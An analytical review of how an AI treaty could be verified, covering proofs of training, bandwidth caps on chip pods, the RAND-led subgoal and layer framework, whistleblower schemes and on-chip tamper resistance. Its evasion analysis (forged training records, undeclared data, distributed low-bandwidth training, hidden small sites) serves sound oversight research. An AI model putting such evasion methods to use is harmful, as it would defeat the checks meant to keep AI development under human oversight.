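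A forger could choose convenient starting weights or arrange the data to steer the model towards a target. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues also require the Prover to compute the random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the data order, from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character of the dataset then produces a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

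They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and simulated several kinds of cheating. Their tests detected a training history spliced from two runs, another with invented checkpoints in the middle, and cases where the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data in a segment. On the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, the memory effect was stronger in larger models, up to a billion parameters.

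Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the Verifier can't test whether a model has memorized a passage that the Verifier doesn't have. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, and the Verifier can then replay that segment. But a Prover who adds a modest amount of data in a few segments would probably avoid detection. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so if the Prover tampers with one and the Verifier replays two at random, the chance of replaying the altered segment is one in nine.

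How much this matters depends on the treaty. A small addition barely changes the FLOP count, so it would hardly weaken a cap on computation. A ban on training with particular dangerous data would be more vulnerable, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect planted backdoors, which take very little data. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data as it goes, so nobody can hash the dataset in advance. Frontier developers rely on reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023, so this gap has grown.

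### Fingerprints at every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has since made additions much easier to catch. Liu and Sharma wanted to help scientists trust each other's results, now that a single machine-learning conference can receive 60,000 submissions and nobody can repeat the expensive experiments.

Their software takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller matrix (a projection), and hashes the result. To keep the projection the same, a cheater would have to alter many weights in any row they change. The fingerprint at the end of one step must also match the fingerprint at the start of the next, which prevents the trainer from adding extra training between them. The software replays 1 per cent of steps, chosen at random after each step is recorded, so the trainer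 can't know in advance which steps will be checked.

Under the sampling formula, if undeclared data enters j steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ʲ, which is 90 per cent for 230 steps but only about 10 per cent for ten. Liu and Sharma measured detection rates that agreed closely with their theory, and their method reliably caught additions that the memory test missed.

Their formal guarantee is weaker against an attacker who designs a change to leave the projection intact. Replay then compares only one randomly chosen weight, so a change to a single row of one matrix would almost certainly go undetected. They searched for useful attacks on the fingerprint in a 100-million-parameter model, but the fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

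The tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest model on two AI chips took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

The overhead would be low enough for a treaty, and the replay happens on the trainer's own machines, so the Verifier doesn't need a matching cluster. But some component on those machines has to record and sign accurately. Liu and Sharma use a program with scrambled code to hide its keys, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. They consider an attacker with ordinary user privileges who controls the training script, data, memory and storage.

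A state also controls the operating system, firmware and chips underneath the program. It can have specialists work on a forgery for years, and they may need to succeed only once, since a working forgery could certify any run the state chose. Some of the checking code shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection for it as "best-effort". Their assumption is reasonable for a scientific leaderboard, but it would not hold against a determined state.

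The security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, but the version with low overheads relies on a scrambled program, which is a weaker safeguard. A treaty could instead put the recording in a device that the Verifier builds or inspects, but that brings back the problem of trusting hardware in the Prover's building.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography could in principle remove the need for both the trusted cluster and the unforgeable program. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset. The Prover translates the arithmetic of training into equations and proves that they hold.

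The obstacle is that proving a calculation takes far more computation than doing it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is also much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 run, would take about six months even for a network that small. Liu and Sharma mention a faster system that proves a step in under a second for a model with 10 million parameters. If its proving time grew in proportion to model size, each step of a trillion-parameter model could take about a day.

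Researchers have responded by trying to prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) recommends starting with fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof. In their protocol, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second.

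That is fast, but it does not show how much computation or what data went into the model. The protocol also works best for catching developers who exaggerate, whereas a treaty violator would prefer to commit to a weak model and hide the strong one. The Verifier would therefore still need something like weight snapshots to connect the committed weights with the chips.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon full proofs will be practical. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) titled their paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but Liu and Sharma class it as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which MIRI hosts, favours re-running sampled work in sealed facilities, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative plan B if they mature. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via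 proofs of compartmentalization* proposes testing data centres for a property that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A Prover could then show the absence of frontier training without revealing secrets or having to prove how any model was trained.

### The distance to frontier runs

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the Verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
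| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Small image classifiers | Storing checkpoints, replaying segments | Access to the transcript and suitable chips |
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training, plus any replay | Access to the transcript and suitable chips |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A program on the Prover's machines |
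| Full zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step | Cryptography |

A Verifier who is allowed to see the files can now check, with little computation, that the training record of a small language model trained on a fixed dataset is broadly true. Frontier runs are far larger. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its 8.8 billion tokens. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the frontier in 2024, is about 1.5 million times as large.

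The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of false records, so sampling is no less effective for larger training runs, but each check is harder. To replay even one segment of a frontier run, the Verifier needs a cluster that can hold the whole model, with chips similar enough to keep the noise within tolerance. Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may take up terabytes.

The experiments also don't test the weight snapshots. Jia, Choi, Liu and their co-authors all worked with complete sets of weights, whereas Shavit's Verifier starts from one shard found on one chip. Shavit thinks forging a history for a shard would be about as hard as forging one for the full model, but offers only an intuition for this. The snapshots matter because they would reveal undeclared training, which transcripts alone can't rule out.

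## The MIRI catalogue of 2024 and limits on bandwidth between chips

Shavit's design depends on firmware that a state can't disable and on clusters that both sides trust, and neither exists yet. Scher and Thiergart cover such methods in their catalogue for MIRI, but also include cruder ones that need little new technology. In the one they develop furthest, inspectors restrict the cables that leave a group of chips, so that the group can't usefully join a large training run. They don't try to find out what the chips have been computing.

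### Three goals and their ratings

The catalogue has three sample goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and showing that a model evaluation (a test of what a model can do) is authentic. Scher and Thiergart chose them to illustrate the range of methods and don't claim that a treaty should adopt them. For example, a cap on the size of training runs stands in for a ban on dangerous development, because nobody can yet define dangerous development well enough to verify such a ban.

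The tables have 114 rows, some of them repeats. Most rows have a feasibility rating and an estimate of the time needed to design and deploy the mechanism. A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably invent what is missing in a year. "Low" means the mechanism is politically intractable or technically very difficult. One entry below, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to an AI chip.

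| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that prove their location by timing signals to known servers | High | 2–4 years |
| Bandwidth limits set by networking equipment | High | 1–2 years |
| Bandwidth limits built into new chips | Medium | 3–5 years |
| Re-running part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
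| FlexHEG | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Confirming that the evaluated model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Software that blocks the operations specific to training | Low | 2–15 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these numbers and call their assumptions "very optimistic". The estimate for bandwidth limits is under a year in one row and one to two years in another. These times are also measured from when governments make the work a priority, so a "high" rating is not a forecast that a mechanism will exist by a given date.

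### Inspectors in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart's main claim is that access can often replace missing technology. The advantage of access is mostly speed. Chips that securely report their own location were at least two years away in 2024, but inspectors could have started counting chips and installing cameras immediately. A FlexHEG might one day check a chip's work without revealing it, but inspectors can already check the work by reading the code.

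Inspections expose some of the inspected state's secrets. Counting chips reveals fairly little, but access to code exposes a model's design and perhaps its weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors live on site, with little contact with home, until what they have learned is out of date, which could take months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly. They also advise states to keep AI data centres off military bases, where inspections would put other secrets at risk.

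Access doesn't entirely remove the need for technology. A cheating state could show inspectors one program and run another, and Scher and Thiergart concede that inspectors may struggle to know whether they are seeing the real code. The claim also depends on their assumption of strong political will, but even with that will, hosts may put secrecy first, as they did in the British warhead exercise of 2010.

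### Work that has to start early

Some items take years however much access states grant. Scher and Thiergart name six:

- FlexHEGs, which need one to three years if engineers add them to existing chips, and two to five if the security goes into new ones
- data centres that both sides trust, which may need hardware that neither side suspects the other of sabotaging
- tracking existing chips and gathering them in fewer places
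- tracking and concentrating the chip supply chain
- chips that are useless for training, which need at least two years of development before mass production
- security strong enough to keep a model's weights in known places, without which a Verifier may be unable to find every running copy

Tracking needs no invention, but it gets harder with delay. Scher and Thiergart put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in 2024. By late 2025 Google alone had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, according to the forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*

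Four difficulties recur throughout the catalogue. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Distributed training lets a developer spread a run over many sites. A state can disguise training as other work if the Verifier judges only from outside. AI may also make cheating easier. A top state hacking operation today is comparable to about 1,000 people working for years, but a future one might have 100,000 AI systems at or above expert level.

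When MIRI summarised the catalogue in March 2026, it repeated these difficulties and did not revise the ratings. It added that the market for chips specialised for inference had grown since 2024. MIRI thinks a determined state might still manage to train on such chips, so a treaty would need chips designed to prevent training. It also noted that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so the third goal is about as distant as before.

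### A fast group with a slow link

A large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Usually, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains on different data. After every step, the groups pool their gradients, which are lists of proposed corrections with one number for each weight. Groups that only run the model for users have no gradients to pool and exchange only text with the outside.

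Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this difference by arranging chips in pods of 128, with normal fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything else. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the cables, and nobody would have to see code, data or weights. The MIRI version works on chips already in use, whereas an earlier proposal would have built the restriction into new chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser variant with an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or the bandwidth between them.

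To find a suitable limit, Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights:

1. Each gradient takes 2 bytes, so a full set is about 810 gigabytes (GB). A training step took 6.2 seconds. Each pod must therefore send and receive about 131 GB per second.
2. When the model is only reading text, 16 chips handle about 5,000 tokens a second, so 128 chips would handle 40,000. It takes 17 bits to identify one token in the model's vocabulary of 128,000. The text entering a pod comes to 85 kilobytes (KB) per second.
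3. Gradients thus need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text.
4. A cheater can narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart allow for pods that exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which lowers the training requirement to 13.1 megabytes (MB) per second.
5. They set the limit at 125 KB per second, or one megabit per second. That is enough for the text but about 100 times too slow for even this economical training run.

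The forum post uses Google's reported traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month to reach a similar figure, about 20 KB per second for a rack with the power of 100 H100s. It suggests a cap of 100 KB per second.

A cheater could also split the model by layers and pass intermediate results from pod to pod, which takes less bandwidth than pooling gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the cap would limit such a run to 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million a second in Meta's training run.

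The bandwidth limit would also hamper honest users, because images and video might not fit through the link and loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to later work. Dishonest users could exploit each opening to pool two days of training across pods, since a full set of gradients crosses in about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. The Verifier could prevent this by letting data flow only inward and checking the incoming file against the hash of a declared model.

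### Low-communication training in 2025 and 2026

The one-megabit limit rests on a guess that cheaters can reduce communication by a factor of 10,000. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) says this cuts communication by up to 500 times for models of up to 10 billion weights, but notes that researchers have done little to test the resulting models on practical tasks.

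Compression further reduces the bandwidth needed. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the team behind Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights, compressed its exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. If pods training Llama did the same and exchanged data every 100 steps, each would need about 9 MB per second, still 72 times the cap.

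*Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a bigger reduction in communication when training a small language model. Two machines exchanged 6.7 GB instead of 200,000 GB, about 30,000 times less, while the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 34.1 to 35.5. The 200,000 GB baseline looks inflated, because ordinary DiLoCo used 94 GB when it synchronised every 128 steps, which implies about 12,000 GB for synchronising at every step. Against that figure, the reduction is about 1,800-fold. Even a 30,000-fold reduction would leave the Llama run needing 35 times the permitted bandwidth.

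*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless repeats a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training now needs a hundredth of the bandwidth between sites that it once did. That is a good objection to a cap near ordinary internet speeds, but a one-megabit cap is low enough to allow for a reduction 100 times larger than that.

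Rahman built a simulator that shows how steeply costs rise as links get slower. It finds the cheapest hardware for a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP in a single cluster, using sites no more powerful than 16 H100s and at most about two years:

| Bandwidth per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits | 168 | $118.6 million |
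| 10 megabits | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

The proposed cap is ten times tighter than the one in the last row. These estimates are rough, because Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model.

The less certain part of the 10,000-fold guess is how long pods can train without exchanging data. The forum post cites work in which researchers trained parts of a model separately, for about 10,000 H100-hours each (about four days on 100 chips), before merging them. If developers could build frontier models this way with little loss, pods would exchange data so rarely that one megabit per second might be enough.

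Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that the cap could fail if generating training data, which is a form of inference, took up most of the compute used in training. The forum post argues that bandwidth limits might barely slow reinforcement learning for this reason. The cap therefore looks most useful against pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of data.

### Small sites beyond the inspectors' reach

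A cap on pods works only where inspectors can check the cables. A state could evade it by keeping undeclared chips at many small sites and connecting them over the public internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that low-communication methods make training harder to detect and shut down, whether it runs across several clusters or on hardware contributed by a community.

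Scher and Thiergart envisioned roughly 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. One such site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is probably too little to reveal the site. Rahman's sites are far smaller. Two of them, with 16 H100s each and a total cost of $1.6 million, could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take 34 sites and $31 million. Exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion.

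The resulting models would be worse than those totals suggest. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest real run of this type that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. But the methods are improving. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that tolerates hardware failures and mixed chip types, both of which a covert network would probably have.

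Rahman thinks bandwidth caps would do little against such a network. A site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a fast connection, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. The traffic would not stand out either, because it is encrypted and each site could manage with less than 40 megabits per second, below the average American connection. After these simulations, MIRI added a limit on memory per site to its draft treaty. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI expects this limit to nearly double the cost of evasion.

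*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* attributes to Mueller the more sceptical view that governing AI computation would require total control of distributed computing and is therefore unrealistic at best. Rahman thinks a register of chips, backed by whistleblowers and inspections, could still work, because spreading a run across clusters wastes computation. At 100 megabits per second, the hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster, and a state hiding the run has to keep all the extra chips off the register.

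## The RAND-led list of 2025: four subgoals and six layers

Scher and Thiergart mostly rated verification mechanisms one at a time, but a mechanism may not be enough on its own. For example, a bandwidth cap doesn't help against chips that inspectors don't know about, and a register of chips doesn't reveal what their owner runs on them. Baker and colleagues asked what a complete set of mechanisms would have to achieve, and how many complete sets a Verifier could have at once. They identified four subgoals and six "layers" of verification, and drew their list of open problems from the gaps they found.

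### Four places to hide a violation

The framework starts from the IAEA's practice of checking that a declaration is both correct and complete. Baker and colleagues divide this into four claims for the Verifier to check:

- 1A: the Prover really did the work it declared.
- 1B: the declared work meets the rules.
- 2A: known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- 2B: the Prover has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips that could serve as one.

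If all four claims are true, a large violation is logically impossible, because any large job is either declared or undeclared and has to run somewhere.

Suppose a treaty bans training large models on data about engineering viruses, and a state wants to do it anyway, using 10,000 H100s for three months. It could lie about the job (1A), for example by declaring a chemistry model and handing over a forged training transcript. The Verifier would then have to discover that the training described in the transcript wouldn't produce the weights.

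The state could also declare the real run but recode the virus sequences to look like something harmless (1B). Re-running the training would reproduce the declared weights, so the Verifier would need good tests of the data and the finished model. Or the state could leave the run out and claim that its chips spent those months answering customers' questions (2A). To catch this, the Verifier would have to work out how much computing the declared jobs actually needed. The state could also put the chips in a building that no inspector knows about (2B), and checks at the declared sites would then find nothing wrong.

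A state that cheats sensibly would pick the option with the lowest risk of detection. If the chances of detection were 95, 80, 90 and 30 per cent, it would choose the secret building, and the treaty's real detection rate would be 30 per cent. Raising the 95 to 99 would not change that rate. The state might do better by running half the job secretly in known data centres and half in a hidden one, if each half were too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by halving each subgoal's threshold.

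Narrower treaties need fewer checks. A cap on how many chips a state owns requires only 2B. A promise to give other countries access to a particular model requires only 1A, because the Verifier just has to confirm that the promised model is producing the answers.

Other researchers now use this numbering to identify which part of the problem they are working on. Cankaya and colleagues aimed their 2026 design for recording a data centre's traffic at 1A and 2A, and left out 2B. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, including the RAND-led one, and finds that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. It also argues that 2B will fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing. Smaller runs fit in smaller, less conspicuous buildings, but they don't make chips under inspection any harder to inspect. If that is right, better checks on declared work will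 do little to raise the regime's overall detection rate.

### Six layers

A layer is a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four subgoals, so that in principle it could verify compliance alone. Three of the layers use technology:

| Layer | 1A: true declarations | 1B: compliant work | 2A: no secret work at known sites | 2B: no hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips sign records of what they ran | Chips run the tests in a sealed area | Chips count their records, which exposes missing ones | Chips refuse forbidden jobs wherever they are |
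| Network taps | Taps record traffic to compare with the declared job | Separate trusted chips run the tests | The same comparison exposes extra jobs | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden jobs |
| Analog sensors | Trusted chips re-run samples of the work | Separate trusted chips run the tests | Sensors compare power use with what the declared jobs need | Inspectors track chips from the factory onwards |

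The remaining layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of staff, and national intelligence. Each applies one method to all four subgoals.

If every layer is sufficient alone, a Verifier who discovers a flaw in the chips can rely on the other five. Making each layer sufficient is a goal for finished systems, and the on-chip layer falls somewhat short of it even in theory. A chip can block forbidden jobs only if its maker built in that function, so someone first has to find the older chips and the factories by other means.

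Baker and colleagues class another 15 methods as supplements, including satellite images, financial audits and security cameras, because a state could clearly evade them or they are too narrow to complete a subgoal. Evading them may still create other risks for the state. For example, it could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, whose staff could reveal it.

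### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The three personnel layers rely on large groups being hard to keep silent. They need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought states could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in under a year.

Published credits give a rough idea of how many people would have to keep the secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and the lists probably leave out many potential witnesses, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. The formula for random checks applies to people too. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 94 per cent for a team the size of GPT-4's but only 18 per cent for a team of 20. A state would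 also pick loyal people for the smaller team and watch them, which would make a report even less likely.

The number of witnesses also depends on how the state cheats. A false declaration involves the researchers, the officials who ordered it and the specialists who fool the Verifier's instruments. A hidden data centre adds builders, guards, maintenance crews, accountants, and suppliers of chips and power. The personnel layers may therefore be most useful for 2B, where other methods are weakest. However, *How to Catch a GPU* notes that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

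**Whistleblower programmes** have a working precedent in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. But the SEC's informants don't usually have to fear that a government has bugged their homes and computers. Someone reporting on a state's secret AI project might, and encrypted email would not protect them. Baker and colleagues therefore propose meetings in person:

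1. The Prover regularly sends all its relevant employees to a nearby office that the Verifier has secured. Every visit lasts the same time, so nobody can tell who said something.
2. A computer there shows the employee the parts of the Prover's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides supervise, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The Verifier takes a hash of the files, to confirm that they match the declaration it received elsewhere.
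4. The employee can report any discrepancy, within agreed limits on what they may disclose.

This procedure can expose a violation that the employee didn't know about. In the hypothetical case, an engineer who had spent months preparing virus sequences would see a declaration about chemistry.

The Prover might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The Verifier could check publication records, ask technical questions and judge whether the group's size is plausible. Any member of a fake group could also expose it. Large suppliers are harder to cover. The chip manufacturer TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so only those closest to the relevant work could attend.

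Informants also need a reason to take the risk. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding them with money and asylum, but only for claims that the Verifier can confirm independently, to discourage invented ones. Scher would extend asylum to the informant's family. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), anticipates that people working on a secret project may also come forward because they fear what they are building. Scher also proposes that employees from several divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. A cover-up would then require some of them to lie in writing rather than just keep quiet.

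**Interviews** are meant to catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Members of a group that has agreed on a false story may contradict each other when inspectors question them separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher and Thiergart suggest interviewing AI workers in neutral locations and guaranteeing their safety. Scher thinks the interviewee's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct, but this could intimidate someone whose government is violating the agreement.

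Researchers disagree about lie detectors. Scher would fund research on them and use even weak results as a reason to investigate further, while acknowledging that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better ones because governments could easily abuse them. Their recommendation has a real drawback, since a reliable lie detector would make interviews much more effective. But a treaty that gave police states such a device might do more harm than the violations it helped detect.

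**National intelligence** is the layer that depends least on the Prover's cooperation. It also has a long record, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Arms control treaties from the first US–Soviet limits in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other with "national technical means", such as satellites, and prohibited interference with them. These treaties are only a partial precedent, because Baker and colleagues' layer also includes human spies and hacking, which states rarely agree to tolerate.

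The evidence is also hard to share. An agency that reveals how it knows about a secret data centre may lose its source, but other countries may not believe it if it doesn't. Baker and colleagues suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to do so. Under MIRI's draft, the treaty organisation would run a division that collects intelligence from all parties and protects their methods. Scher warns that AI research is harder to spot than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

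A tip from any of these layers will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspect site or team more intensively, and then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, the Verifier could require the Prover to switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.

### Fewer people to ask

People who work on AI can act as witnesses, but AI systems are taking over some of that work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that human leaders, data-centre staff and overseers of the AI systems would remain even if AI could do all the engineering. In June 2026, Scher wrote that AI will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. An AI system that does research is easy to copy, and its copies are much harder to detect than a human team.

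This would affect the subgoals unevenly. A false declaration or a secret job in a known data centre might need only a few officials, while a new hidden data centre would still need builders and suppliers.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI whistleblowers. A treaty could require developers to train their automated engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could remove this training, but the people who did so would become witnesses. That helps only if there are enough of them and they are less loyal than the officials who gave the order. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of people.

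### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". Suppose each layer has a probability q of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − q⁶, so six mediocre layers that each miss half of all violations would together catch 98 per cent. But suppose there is also a probability c that the state finds one method that defeats all six. The chance of detection becomes

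(1 − c)(1 − q⁶).

If c is 20 per cent, this comes to 79 per cent, and no number of extra layers can raise it above 80.

When one state controls the chips, the buildings and the staff, several layers can fail for the same reason. A small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once. The network-tap and sensor layers both depend on tamper-evident equipment inside the Prover's buildings and on separate trusted chips to analyse the results, so a flaw in either the equipment or the chips could compromise both layers. Layers can also work against each other. Baker and colleagues note that better computer security, which AI developers want to protect their weights, might make it harder for intelligence agencies to hack in and look for violations.

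Every layer except intelligence also needs the host's cooperation to work well, so a government could obstruct the other five at once. But it couldn't do this without being noticed, and the treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors do.

The best argument for independence is that a state needs people to defeat the technology. To sabotage its own chips, it needs someone to find or design the weakness and someone to get it into production. One of Baker's interviewees, who had worked in chip manufacturing, said that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because it requires several approvals and the company tests for anomalies. Another interviewee estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking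 hardware. A Verifier could offer most of these researchers a chance to report what they know. But a state's intelligence services may well employ others whom academics have never met.

The Verifier can also buy its taps and sensors from suppliers it trusts, so the Prover would not necessarily control all the hardware. Even so, a treaty between great powers would probably have closer to three independent checks (on the chips, the equipment around them, and the people) than six. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, treats the number of mechanisms and the independence of the inspectors as separate variables when it scores the verification systems of 31 arms control agreements.

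### The problems on the list

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations. For each mechanism, they looked for ways to cheat, proposed a fix, and repeated this until any further improvement seemed to need a substantial research project of its own. After filtering for difficulty, neglect, importance and low risk of abuse, they were left with these problems:

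| Area | What researchers or states still have to do |
|---|---|
| On-chip features | Establish which program a chip ran and where its model and data were, even if the owner disguised them |
| | Check that a finished chip matches its published design |
| | Develop open, thoroughly tested security components, and get them into leading AI chips |
| Network taps | Prove from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the declared job |
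| | Build suitable taps, or find existing ones |
| | Build small clusters that both sides can physically secure |
| Analog sensors | Detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run |
| | Predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw |
| | Build suitable sensors and tamper-proof server cases |
| All technical layers | Fund the research, run pilot programmes, and have skilled attackers test the results |

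The personnel layers have no entries, partly because of the filters and partly because the research was unclassified. Their absence may wrongly suggest that these layers have no open problems, but nobody knows how well a whistleblower programme would work against a determined state.

Most of the listed problems were getting little or no work in early 2025, but this finding partly reflects how Baker and colleagues chose them, since neglect was one of their criteria. That criterion probably didn't affect the finding much. They name 11 other problems that they left out, most of them because they seemed to need little research. They excluded only two mainly because many people were already studying them: deciding which chips a treaty should cover, and testing models for dangerous abilities.

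At least one of the omissions now looks doubtful. Baker and colleagues thought engineers could make a model's outputs exactly repeatable without much new research. A year later, Cankaya and colleagues still found that small variations in those outputs, caused by rounding, were by far the largest remaining channel for smuggling information past their device. Newer software can, however, remove much of the variation.

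Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every weakness they identified, but don't claim the answers already work. They expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the listed problems. Until then, a Verifier would have to rely mainly on people.

They also warn that a state can obey a rule without removing the danger the rule was meant to address. A model trained with less than the permitted computation, or one that scores below the limit on a safety test, may still be dangerous. In the invented treaty, the state could give up its virus data, declare everything honestly and pass all four checks, but its model might still learn from ordinary biology papers how to engineer a virus.

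## On-chip mechanisms and tamper resistance against a state

Baker and colleagues think security features built into AI chips could eventually give a Verifier the most exact evidence of any layer, because the chip handles all the code and data the Verifier wants to know about. These features also face the hardest security problem, because the Prover owns the chips, can study them in a laboratory for years, and may control the company that designed them. Whether a feature works depends on how far the Prover is able and willing to exploit these advantages, and researchers have made different assumptions about that.

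### Companies, smugglers and states

Shavit considers a state that can defeat the protections on its own chips but usually leaves physical damage. Scher and Thiergart consider one that spends billions of dollars on evasion, and Baker and colleagues consider one that may control the chip's designer and factory. The most precise description of a state attacker is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for AI companies that want to resist the most capable states. It describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

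The proposed standard, however, is designed for a thief trying to get into someone else's building, past walls, guards and vetted staff. Under a treaty, the attacker owns the building and employs the guards, so a chip that meets the standard might still be inadequate.

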